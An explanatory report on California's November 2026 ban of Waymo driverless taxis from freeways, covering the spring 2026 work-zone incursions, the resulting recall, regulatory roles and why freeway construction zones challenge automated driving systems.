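# California's November 2026 ban on Waymo freeway driving and Waymo's national freeway pause

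## Waymo's driverless cars and how they came to use freeways

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from every freeway in the state. On 5 November three of the taxis had driven into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. The DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed to similar incidents in May. On the day of the ban Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped selling freeway rides in all five US areas that had them, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It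 was the company's second freeway halt of the year, as Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The cars kept running on other roads.

### The driving system and the people behind it

Nobody sits in the driver's seat of a Waymo taxi. An automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software, steers, brakes and accelerates the car. Waymo calls its system the Waymo Driver.

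An ADS repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) detect what is around the car. Software identifies objects in those signals, such as a truck, a cyclist or a row of cones, and places them on a detailed map that Waymo prepares before it opens an area. The map shows things that seldom move, such as lane lines, kerbs, signs and ramps. Prediction software then estimates where each moving object is likely to go over the next few seconds, and a planner picks a path and a speed. Much of the system consists of neural networks that engineers train on recorded and simulated driving instead of writing a rule for every situation, so when a car behaves oddly there may be no single faulty line of code to find.

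Waymo also has remote staff, who can help a car but do not drive it. When the software cannot resolve a scene, the car sends a request to a worker who can see its camera feeds. The worker might answer a question, such as whether a road is closed, mark a lane as unavailable, or propose a path around an obstacle. The ADS keeps control of the steering and brakes and does not have to follow the proposal. If the car still cannot move, Waymo can send someone to drive it away. This system suits city streets, where a car can usually wait for an answer. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 95 feet every second, so it would cover nearly a thousand feet if a worker took ten seconds to reply.

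Two generations of the system carried passengers in 2026. The fifth runs on the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric SUV, and the sixth on the Ojai, an electric van from the Chinese maker Zeekr. Waymo designed the sixth generation to cost less and use fewer sensors. The design it presented in 2024 had 13 cameras and four lidars, compared with 29 cameras and five lidars in the fifth generation. Both have six radars. Washenko reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026) that the Ojai opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) put the number of Ojais in the commercial fleet that month at about 300. A single recall of fifth-generation systems in June covered 3,871 units. The difference between generations matters for recalls because a filing can cover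 only one of them.

### Who regulates what

California's rules start with the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, areas, speeds and conditions in which an ADS is designed to drive. A company describes its ODD to the DMV, which approves it. Waymo also described its ODD to another state agency, in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). The ODD covers freeways, highways, city streets and rural roads, at every speed limit and every hour of the day, in rain and in fog. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. If a car meets conditions outside its ODD, the ADS is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means pulling over somewhere safe and stopping.

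The approved ODD sets the widest range of conditions in which Waymo may run its cars. Waymo reserves the right to operate well within that range, and to change the limits for some or all of its cars by time of day, weather or particular road features. A Waymo car can therefore lose the use of a freeway either because the company narrows its own operations, which it can also reverse on its own, or because the state narrows the approved ODD. In November 2026 both happened on the same day, and outside California only Waymo's own decision applied.

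The DMV issues separate permits for testing and deployment. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver aboard and then without one before it applies to deploy. Mishra (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles. A deployment permit allows a company to operate driverless cars for the public, and Waymo has held one since 30 September 2021. The DMV can suspend a permit or restrict it, as it did here by barring Waymo from freeways.

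To charge passengers, Waymo also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). It received approval for driverless paid service in August 2023, almost two years after its DMV permit. The commission also reviews service changes that affect passenger safety. After the DMV enlarged Waymo's territory in November 2025, the company had to submit a revised passenger safety plan to the commission, which it did on 28 January 2026.

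The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not license driving systems before they go on the road. It deals with defects, mostly after they appear, and its authority is national, while the DMV's is limited to California.

### A recall without a repair shop

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must issue a recall by filing a Part 573 report with NHTSA, which describes the defect, how the company learned of it and how it plans to repair it. NHTSA numbers the report and publishes it. With ordinary cars, the hard part is often getting the repairs done, because thousands of owners have to hear about the problem and bring their cars in, and many never do.

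Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that it owns every vehicle the recall might affect, so it has no other owners to contact. It can send new software to all of the vehicles without a dealer visit. The recall applies to the driving system. In its acknowledgement of the filing, NHTSA (2026) listed the product as Waymo's "5th Generation ADS" and did not mention Jaguar in that entry.

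A recall announcement is therefore a poor guide to whether the cars are safe that day. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its system because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

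In spring 2026, Waymo issued a recall before it had a final repair. As an interim remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. It had made these changes on every affected car by 20 April. In its reply, NHTSA (2026) told the company to file an amended report once it could describe the final remedy. It also reminded Waymo to submit a draft of its letter notifying owners, although Waymo owns the whole fleet.

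This interim remedy shrinks the ODD. It can prevent harm effectively, but it leaves the fault in the software. Completion rates, the usual measure of a recall's progress, are of very little use here because Waymo can update every car. The more important test is whether the new software fixes the problem. If NHTSA doubts that it does, the agency can open a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier repair worked.

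### From employee rides to paying passengers

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. For the next five years, its public service stayed on city and suburban roads. In January 2025, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that Waymo employees would start riding driverless cars on the 10 and the 405, two of the busiest freeways in Los Angeles, and that the company had set no date for opening these rides to the public. Employees and their guests had been taking driverless freeway rides for more than a year by the time Waymo offered them to the public, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

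Waymo had the state's permission to take passengers on freeways for at least six months before it offered the rides, so the timing was its own choice. On 17 March 2025 the DMV approved an application with an ODD that included freeways, and the CPUC approved it on 1 May. The ODD had since stayed the same, apart from the map of the territory. Dmitri Dolgov, one of Waymo's two chief executives, described driverless freeway operation as "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master".

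Waymo began offering driverless taxi rides on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025. It was the first company to do so in the US, Insurance Journal reported in *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The rides were available around the clock, at first only to some of the riders who had signed up to try new features. Waymo said a car would take the freeway when that route was "meaningfully faster", as quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025).

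Waymo argued that its cars were ready for freeways in *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). It cited millions of freeway miles with employees and guests in the three areas, along with "comprehensive testing", operational preparation and work with safety officials. The post did not break down the miles, give a crash rate for them, or mention construction, so readers could not tell from it how the cars behaved when a crew had closed a lane.

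### Why the freeway matters to a taxi service

On the day of the launch, Waymo also extended its Bay Area service down the whole Peninsula to San Jose and began kerbside pickups at San Jose Mineta International Airport. The larger service area made freeway access more important. A taxi can cross a small city on surface streets without losing much time, but going from downtown San Francisco to San Jose that way means dozens of miles of traffic lights, while a human driver can take US 101. Waymo said freeways cut travel time by up to 50% in some cases, according to Telematics Wire's *Waymo Robotaxis hit highways in United States* (2025). By that figure, some trips take twice as long without freeways.

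Freeway access matters most for airport trips, since airports tend to lie well outside the city centre and passengers have planes to catch. Waymo (2025) called airports "a top destination" in its review of 2025. It had served Phoenix Sky Harbor for years, and during 2025 it won permits for San Jose and San Francisco International.

Nine days after the launch, on 21 November 2025, the DMV expanded the area where Waymo could deploy. Until then, the company could operate on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and, in the south, mainly inside the Los Angeles city limits. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, the new territory covered the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. The same amendment allowed Waymo to deploy its Ojai vehicle. The expansion made Waymo's existing freeway access much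 more valuable, because hardly anyone would take a taxi across a territory of that size on surface streets.

Freeway service spread more slowly outside California. Waymo usually opens a city in stages, first with a trained specialist behind the wheel, then with only employees as riders, then with the public, and adds freeways as a further step. Miami got freeway rides in April 2026, according to WLRN's *Waymo is headed to the highway, and Miami is welcome to ride* (2026). Austin had them by November, but Atlanta, which Waymo had named alongside Austin in its launch post, did not. The August edition of Waymo's *From the road* (2026) said the company was about to begin driverless freeway tests in Dallas, the last step before offering those routes to the public. When the order came, passengers could ride on freeways in five areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami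 and Austin.

News reports disagree about how many areas Waymo served. Potter counted 15, as did Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in CNN's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 and attributed the figure to Waymo. Waymo's own announcements add up to 15. In the spring of 2026, its *Service areas* listed nine places where people could book through Waymo's app and two more, Austin and Atlanta, where they had to book through Uber. Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September, and Waymo put the total at 14 in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026). Las Vegas followed two weeks later, as Chen reported in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas* (2026). The count of 13 most likely leaves out the two Uber cities, but that explanation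 doesn't fully fit because CNN's five freeway areas "of 13" include Austin. Fifteen is the better figure for November 2026, with freeway service in five of those areas.

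## Why freeway work zones are hard for an automated driver

Waymo has driven millions of miles in cities, but its cars have repeatedly got into trouble on the interstate. For years the driverless-car industry had expected freeways to be "the easy part" and dense cities to be the real test, as Andrew Hawkins wrote in The Verge on 26 November 2026 (quoted in Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?*, 2026).

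There were good reasons to expect freeways to be easier than city streets. A car on a freeway mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. It rarely meets a pedestrian, a cyclist or a four-way intersection, and it never has to turn left across oncoming traffic. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this is why many self-driving projects, including Tesla's, tried freeways before surface streets. By 2013, Waymo's cars could drive on freeways with an employee supervising. City driving looked much harder, and Waymo (2021) listed narrow streets, unusual road geometry, blocked views and constantly changing layouts among its difficulties. Even after the California ban, Torchinsky (2026), in *Waymo Is Taking Their Cars Off All US Highways*, was puzzled by the freeway failures because he would have expected highways to be easier.

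The employee in the 2013 car matters a great deal, though. Suppose a freeway system makes one serious mistake every thousand miles. It is a useful product if an attentive person is at the wheel, but at 65 miles an hour a driverless car would make a serious mistake about every 15 hours, with nobody there to correct it. Ordinary freeway driving is easy, but a driverless service also has to handle rare situations such as work zones. These are harder because the painted lanes no longer show where to drive, and an empty stretch of asphalt may be empty because people are about to work on it.

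### A lane closure at 65 miles an hour

US road crews follow the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), the national standard for signs, signals and road markings. The latest edition is the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023). California's amended version took effect on 18 January 2026, according to Roundabout Technologies' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026).

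When a crew closes the right lane of a California freeway with a 65 mph limit, a driver in that lane first passes a series of orange warning signs. *Temporary Traffic Control Elements* (2026), a chapter of the manual from Caltrans, the state's transportation department, recommends minimum distances that put the farthest of three signs almost a mile before the closure. The driver then reaches the taper, a diagonal line of cones that starts at the edge of the road and gradually closes the lane. Past the taper, the cones run straight along the edge of the closed lane. Behind them there may be an empty buffer, then the workers and their machines. The cones end after the work area, where a sign may mark the return to normal driving.

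For speeds of 45 mph or more, the manual gives the minimum length of a merging taper as

L = W × S,

where L is the length in feet, W is the width of the closed lane in feet and S is the speed in miles per hour. S can be the posted limit, the speed that 85% of drivers stayed within at off-peak times before the work began, or the speed that engineers expect. A 12-foot lane at 65 mph needs 12 × 65 = 780 feet. A car at that speed passes the whole taper in 8.2 seconds.

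| Part of the closure | Distance at 65 mph | Time to pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest warning sign to the next | 2,640 feet | 28 seconds |
| Middle sign to the nearest | 1,500 feet | 16 seconds |
| Nearest sign to the taper | 1,000 feet | 10 seconds |
| Taper | 780 feet | 8 seconds |
| Suggested buffer before the work | 645 feet | 7 seconds |

A driver who sees every sign therefore has about 54 seconds' notice before the first cone. The taper also gives freeway drivers more time to merge than city drivers get, provided they understand what they are seeing. On a 25 mph street, the manual uses a different formula, W × S² / 60, which gives a taper of 125 feet, or 3.4 seconds of driving.

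The cones leave large gaps. Federal guidance limits the spacing in feet to the speed limit in a taper and twice the speed limit on a straight section, or 65 and 130 feet at the 65 mph limit here. Caltrans' *TTC Zone Channelizing Devices* (2026) sets tighter maximums of 50 and 100 feet. On shorter projects, the maximum drops to 25 feet where the road has no markings or the cones contradict them. Freeway cones need to be only 28 inches tall, and a car can hit one without damage, so they guide traffic but don't physically block it.

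A Jaguar I-Pace is about 15 feet long and a little over six feet wide, so six would fit nose to tail in a 100-foot gap. To cross the line of cones without touching one, a car has to move sideways by roughly its own width within that gap. At 65 mph it has about one second to do this and must swerve firmly. At 30 mph it has more than two seconds, enough for something close to a normal lane change.

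The taper is harder to drive through without hitting a cone. With cones 50 feet apart, each one stands about nine inches farther into the lane than the last, so a car that drove straight on would hit about eight of them. A car that enters a closed lane without knocking anything over has more likely steered in from the open lane beside it. NHTSA's file on the June recall describes cars that entered this way, driving between the cones marking off the adjacent lane.

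### Learning of the closure in advance

The safest way to handle a closure is to know about it before the trip starts and choose another route. Waymo's map of permanent features needs a temporary layer for closures. Road agencies can supply part of that layer through the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format developed with the US Department of Transportation for publishing work zones to navigation apps and vehicle makers. A record can give the road and direction, where the work starts and ends, the affected lanes, the planned times, and whether the agency has verified a position or only estimated it. Publishing is voluntary, so coverage varies from place to place.

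A closure record can be wrong even if the agency publishes it on time, because the crew may start late, finish early or close a different lane. Caltrans allows the work area to move as the job progresses, and notes that one project can contain several work areas miles apart. If Waymo blocks the whole project on its map, its cars can't use miles of open freeway. If it blocks only the listed work area and the crew has moved on, a car may arrive at cones that the map does not show.

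Some closures are unplanned. A crash, a fallen ladder or a broken guardrail can close a lane within minutes, and a police traffic break can slow every lane at once. FHWA considers information technology in work zones effective for monitoring traffic and informing travellers, but travellers only need to know that there is a delay ahead. A feed that is good enough for a navigation app may therefore not be detailed enough for a driverless car, which needs to know which lane is closed and where the closure begins.

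Advance notice still helps because it keeps cars away from the closures that agencies report. Waymo's repair for the June recall included operational changes to better identify planned work zones, although Waymo did not name the source of the closure data in its filing with NHTSA. For unreported closures, the car has to rely on its own sensors.

### Recognising the work zone

Waymo has long experience with construction on surface streets. Waymo (2023) said its cars drove around active sites day and night, responded to handheld signs and changed lanes for road work even where the proper signs were missing. Freeway sites use much of the same equipment, but the car has to recognise it from much farther away.

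*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best public evidence on how well software recognises work zones. The Carnegie Mellon team collected 7,416 images from 18 US cities. They took about a third of them with a phone while driving around Pittsburgh and picked the rest from existing road videos. They labelled 15 kinds of object, including cones, drums, barriers, workers and arrow boards, and recorded the text and symbols on more than 8,000 sign instances.

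The researchers first tried two general-purpose vision models that can look for any object a user names. They scored the models by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects, raises fewer false alarms and outlines objects more accurately. The general models scored 2.9 and 4.2, while a more conventional detector trained on the new images scored 29.9. Most of the improvement came from the training data, because older driving datasets contain very few work zones. In BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, the trained detector found 411 work-zone images, about 0.4% of the total, while one of the general models found 32.

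Distance made the task much harder. The trained detector scored 43.8 on large objects and 16 on small ones. That gap matters on a freeway, where a 28-inch cone 645 feet away looks about as tall as a pencil is wide when held six feet from the eye.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that barriers, police cars and work vehicles look different from city to city, and that adding images from more cities raised the detector's score by 7.4 points. A detector trained on one city and tested on the others scored well below one trained on all the cities, even after the researchers applied existing methods for adapting it. On a more lenient version of the score, the gap was 5.4 points for cones and 20.7 for vertical panels, the upright striped boards that crews sometimes use in place of cones. Waymo faces a version of this problem as it expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its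 glitches* (2026) described cars in new cities encountering situations for which they had no scripted response.

These scores do not measure Waymo's system, which has lidar, radar and a huge private store of driving data. The general models also date from before 2024, and vision models have improved greatly since then. Researchers are still working on the problem, as in the German-funded paper *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The shortage of examples probably affects Waymo too. A company can drive millions of freeway miles and collect relatively few examples of closures, and even fewer with an unusual layout. Nearly all the ROADWork images show daytime scenes in good weather, but crews often close freeway lanes at night.

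False alarms are also a problem. A stack of cones on the shoulder or the back of a truck does not close a lane. Ghosh and colleagues labelled only about 80% of their images as active work zones, even though they had chosen the images because they contained road-work objects. Engineers have to make the software report a work zone early enough that cars don't reach the taper at full speed, but not so readily that they brake on open freeways for no reason.

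### Working out which side is open

After detecting the cones, the software still has to join them into a line and decide which side is open to traffic. The painted lane markings usually remain in place and may lead into the closed area. Human drivers follow the cones instead, almost without thinking. An ADS that relies heavily on a detailed lane map has to give the cones more weight than the paint, but only where the cones mark a closure.

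A line of cones can be ambiguous. Caltrans allows crews to use cones to close a lane or to divide two open lanes running in the same direction, and 200 feet of either arrangement can look identical from the driver's seat. The taper, the arrow board, or the signs upstream would show which it is, but a tall truck ahead may block the car's view of all of them. By the time the truck moves over, the car may be alongside the straight section, with an empty lane behind the cones.

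The signs contain much of the missing information, but software has trouble reading them from a distance. Ghosh and colleagues tested a text-reading system on work-zone signs. It read 56% of words correctly overall, but only 13% on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping and enlarging each sign raised the result for small signs to 34.5%. The team also trained a model on the paths of real cars to predict where a car should go through a work zone. It placed 75.3% of paths within half a degree of the real one. At 645 feet, half a degree is more than five feet sideways, close to half a lane.

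Identifying every object correctly may not be enough either. In one of the team's video sequences, a worker holds up a "stop" sign, lets a truck pass and then turns the sign to "slow", which changes what an approaching car should do even though the worker hasn't moved.

### Ranking the closure against other hazards

A planner compares possible paths and picks one with a low total penalty. Hitting another car carries a large penalty, and driving into a work zone should too, but the planner may have to weigh one against the other within a fraction of a second. Suppose traffic ahead stops suddenly, and the lane to the right, behind a row of cones, is empty. If the penalty for crossing the cones is too small, the planner will avoid the stopped traffic by steering into the empty lane, towards the workers.

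Waymo described this kind of error in its June recall, saying that its cars could enter work zones by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", by failing to recognise the zone, or both. A car with the first fault can detect the cones and still drive between them, so better detection alone would not fix it.

An automated car sometimes needs to cross a line of cones, so an absolute ban on crossing would not work. A police officer may wave traffic into a closed lane, and swerving into an empty buffer can be better than hitting a stopped truck at 65 mph. Caltrans notes that the buffer may give an errant vehicle some room to recover. Engineers need to set a penalty for crossing that is high enough to keep the car out in almost every case but low enough to let it escape in a real emergency, and they have few recorded emergencies to base it on.

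### Acting in time, or stopping

Road designers allow a driver 645 feet to stop from 65 mph on a level road, the same distance as the suggested buffer. The standard calculation allows 2.5 seconds for the driver to react, or about 240 feet, and then about 405 feet of firm but controlled braking. With the same braking, a computer that reacted in half a second would still need more than 450 feet. The designers' allowance is 155 feet from 25 mph on a level road and 728 feet from 65 mph on a 6% downhill slope.

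California requires the reflective bands on cones along state highways to be visible at 1,000 feet at night to a person with good eyesight and legal high beams. If the ADS also first recognises the cones at 1,000 feet and needs the full 645 feet to stop, it has 355 feet, or less than four seconds, to decide. If it recognised them at 500 feet, it could not stop comfortably. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* says that freeway driving in general requires a system to plan farther ahead and react faster than city driving does.

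A car that stops on a city street to wait for remote help may annoy other drivers, but most are moving slowly and can go around it. A car that stops in a freeway lane is in the path of drivers who expect to keep moving, and a driver behind a truck may not see it until the truck changes lanes. Drivers who need to stop on a freeway usually use the shoulder, but in a work zone the crew may have closed that too. Torchinsky listed the danger of stopping as one reason highway driving is as demanding as city driving.

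A car already inside the closure has no good options. Continuing takes it toward the workers, and stopping may block construction trucks. To leave early, it has to cross the cones again and merge with faster traffic from a lane where other drivers don't expect a car.

Slowing down early is a reasonable compromise because it gives the car more time without stopping it in traffic. Waymo's June repair made cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a work zone, and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one. But slowing is not always enough. The spring recall that led Waymo to tighten its weather limits concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping. The hazard was different, but those cars also had to decide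 at speed whether a lane was fit to drive on, and they continued when they should have stopped.

### Koopman's explanation

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, wrote about the work-zone failures in June. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argued that Waymo relied on temporary restrictions that were hard to make work in practice. A company can tell its cars to avoid known work zones, but that only helps if it knows where they all are, and he doubted that anyone could track every hazard in real time.

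Work areas move and some closures begin without notice, which is a strong objection to relying on maps and data feeds. Waymo's experience in spring 2026 roughly fits this objection. The company improved its cars' awareness of planned closures after incursions in April, but more cars drove into closed lanes in May. In its filing, however, Waymo attributes the May incursions to poor recognition and poor ranking of hazards, and does not say whether it knew about those closures beforehand. A perfect list of work zones might have kept the cars away, but it would not have corrected the software that drove them between the cones.

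Koopman also read the recall as describing cars that drove into the closed part of the road, for instance to get around backed-up traffic. That is a plausible example of the ranking error, since a stationary queue is an obvious freeway hazard. However, Waymo did not specify the hazards, and its wording could also cover cars that failed to recognise the work zone. Koopman's example probably explains only some of the incursions.

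His third, more tentative suggestion was that the repairs might have kept failing because of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which engineers train one large system to go from sensor data to driving decisions instead of building a separate part for each task. With separate parts, an engineer can raise the penalty for crossing cones without changing the cone detector. In an end-to-end system, the preference for an empty lane may be spread across millions of learned values, and retraining the system on work zones could change how it drives elsewhere. That could explain why a repair works in testing but fails on a slightly different road. There is little public evidence either way. Waymo described separate improvements to recognition, ranking and speed, but a company can also train an end-to-end system to improve each of those. On the recall form, Waymo left the field for the cause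 of the defect blank.

Freeway work zones are harder than city ones mainly because of speed. A car at 25 mph can recognise a closure 200 feet away and still stop before the first cone, whereas a car at 65 mph would pass that cone in about two seconds, still travelling fast. None of the arguments above is enough by itself to explain the difference, because city crews also close streets without notice and Waymo's cars use the same learned software in cities.

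## April to July 2026: the first work-zone entries, pause and recall

On 11 April 2026, five months after Waymo began selling freeway rides, one of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise a sign closing a ramp and drove past it into a work zone. Five more cars did the same in Phoenix on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area left open freeway lanes and drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. After these 13 entries, Waymo kept passengers off freeways in every US market for about ten weeks and recalled 3,871 driving systems.

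The main public record of the incursions is recall 26E035, for which Waymo filed a Part 573 report with NHTSA in June and an amended report on 2 July. Both reports give the same history of the events. Waymo promised a repair in two general sentences in the first report and described what it had done in the amended one.

The count of thirteen events is a minimum, because Waymo wrote that its safety committee had weighed "these and other events" before the company restricted freeway driving on 19 May. Waymo did not describe the other events.

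### Phoenix, 11 and 19 April

A car that misses a ramp-closure sign follows its planned route onto the ramp and is already inside the closure when it reaches cones or machines. Waymo did not say whether anything besides signs was in the six cars' way.

The Phoenix work zones were "pre-planned", so in principle Waymo could have known about them before the cars set off. Scott Moura of UC Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies made this point in an interview for *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (Johns, 2026), saying that highway agencies were already feeding construction data into exchanges that connect to vehicles.

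Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews road incidents, began a series of meetings on 20 April, nine days after the first incursion and one day after the next five. The committee limited freeway driving until the company had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of and response to freeway closures.

Waymo did not tell NHTSA where this limit applied or when it ended. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported that the committee had suspended highway operations in Phoenix, which is the most likely location because all six incursions happened there. The limit probably lasted less than a month, because the Miami Herald listed Phoenix among the four areas that had freeway service just before the wider pause in May.

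### The Bay Area, 18 May

In its one-sentence account of 18 May, Waymo said seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction "by driving between cones" separating those lanes from the adjacent one. Waymo did not name a road, give times or speeds for the individual cars, mention passengers or police, or say whether all seven had met the same closure. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* (2026) noted that there were no reported injuries or deaths.

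Elliot Slade, a San Francisco resident who was riding home with his fiancée, gave the fullest account from inside a car. He told Johns they were about five minutes into a journey on Highway 101 when they reached the construction. The car first tried to merge into other lanes. Then, he said, "it went through the cones and then sped up straight away". A nearby highway patrol car began to chase them, and someone shouted "Stop Waymo".

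Slade said the car was going 70 mph in an interview with the television station KPIX, quoted in The Washington Times (2026). He said it was heading towards what looked like trucks and police, and that "no one was picking up" when the couple tried to get help. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood, where a Waymo representative called them. The company offered three free rides worth up to $40 each.

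Slade had also written in posts dated 19 May that the car swerved around huge trucks and "sped away from the cops" during the ride (SFist, 2026).

The Washington Times identified Slade's car as one of the seven, and the date, the region and the kind of closure all match. His account also fits the filing on the main point, since Waymo admitted that its cars might enter work zones and "drive at speed" there. The only sources for the 70 mph speed, the trucks and the chase are Slade's account and the videos he posted. Slade wrote that the car "blasted through cones", while Waymo wrote that its cars drove between them, but the two could easily look the same from the back seat.

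In a post quoted in BroBible's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police*, Slade wrote that "a remote operator or something came on board" just before the trouble started and told the couple to keep their seatbelts on. The car then tried to merge, failed, and drove through the cones. SFist interpreted a second video from Slade as showing that a remote operator had taken over the car. That is a stronger claim than Slade's own, and it conflicts with Waymo's statement that its remote staff don't steer. Slade may have heard a support agent or a recording. A remote worker could still have given the car bad advice, but Waymo's filing doesn't establish whether one did.

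The filing does contain one indirect sign that the police response mattered. In the July amendment, Waymo told NHTSA that its new software also improved how a car responds to authorised emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a work zone. Nothing in the defect description or the history of events explains this change. Waymo probably found something wrong with how at least one car had reacted to the police, as Slade's account suggests.

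### Twelve incursions on two days

Twelve of the 13 incursions happened on two days, five on one and seven on the other. Waymo's cars share their software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too, until the company blocks the road on its map or the crew leaves. Human drivers make such mistakes more or less independently, so the driver after one who misreads a closure will usually get it right. Clusters like Waymo's would be expected if several cars met the same closure, although the company did not give the locations.

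When Waymo paused freeway rides in May, it said in its defence that its vehicles safely navigated construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist. At that rate, the fleet would have passed about 380,000 work zones from 11 April to 18 May. There were 13 reported incursions in that period, or about one for every 29,000 zones. But Waymo did not limit the 10,000 to freeways, and its cars operate mostly on surface streets, where construction is common and speeds are low. All 13 incursions were on freeways, so the rate for freeway closures must be higher than one in 29,000, perhaps much higher. Nobody outside Waymo can calculate it without knowing how many freeway closures the cars passed.

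### A missed sign and two software faults

Waymo said the Bay Area incursions happened because its cars wrongly ranked other freeway hazards above the closure, failed to recognise the closure, or did both. It did not say how many of the seven cars had each fault.

Some news reports conflated the Bay Area incidents with those in Phoenix. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) described more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. By Waymo's account, only the Phoenix cars did that. The Bay Area cars were on an open freeway and moved sideways into one closed lane.

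Of the two faults, failing to recognise a closure is more like missing a ramp sign, because in both cases the car fails to detect that the road ahead is closed. But a car has to identify a lane closure from cones and other clues rather than from words on a single sign, so reading ramp signs perfectly would not have helped.

A car could also detect a closure and enter it anyway because its software ranked the options wrongly. This may have happened on Slade's ride. Signs, lights and cones were in plain view, and the car went through the cones only after it tried to merge and could not get into the other lanes. The software may have rated forcing its way into traffic as more dangerous than entering the empty lane. But a car that misclassified the empty lane as open could have behaved the same way, so the ride does not show which fault was responsible.

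### The pause and the recall decision

The Field Safety Committee met on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area incursions, and restricted freeway driving again. In April it had asked for operational changes, but this time it was stricter and decided that the restriction would stay until Waymo could identify and deal with the root causes.

Waymo confirmed the pause to reporters on Thursday 21 May. It covered all four areas that had freeway service at the time, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, while rides on surface streets continued. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Waymo was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and expected to resume soon. Waymo did not tie the decision to any particular incident. The pause came at the start of the Memorial Day weekend, and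 Bay Area riders could no longer take a Waymo to San Francisco International Airport by freeway. A day before confirming the pause, the company had also stopped all service in four southern cities because of bad weather and flooded roads.

On 1 June a second internal body, Waymo's Safety Board, reviewed the problem and asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction. On 8 June it decided on a recall. Federal rules give a manufacturer five working days to report a defect after finding it. The public copy of Waymo's report is dated 17 June, but NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), dates the report 12 June, which was within the limit.

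The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems made between 17 March 2022 and 19 May 2026, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo recalled only the systems that could drive on freeways with nobody at the wheel, although InsideEVs described them as all of the company's fifth-generation vehicles. The last production date is the day the committee restricted freeway driving. Systems made later were probably excluded because Waymo put them into service without freeway access. The recall also excluded the sixth-generation Ojai vans, and Waymo did not say whether their software had the same faults.

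In its acknowledgement letter, NHTSA listed the freeway restriction as the interim remedy and said the final repair was still under development. This was Waymo's second recall in just over a month. The earlier one, for flooded roads, had also started with an interim remedy.

Koopman objected to this order of events. If the April problem was serious enough to restrict freeway driving, Koopman asked, why did Waymo not issue a recall from the start, and did it at least report its quick fixes to NHTSA? In May, Waymo said it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators", in a statement to CNBC quoted by The Washington Times. It is unclear whether Waymo told them anything in April.

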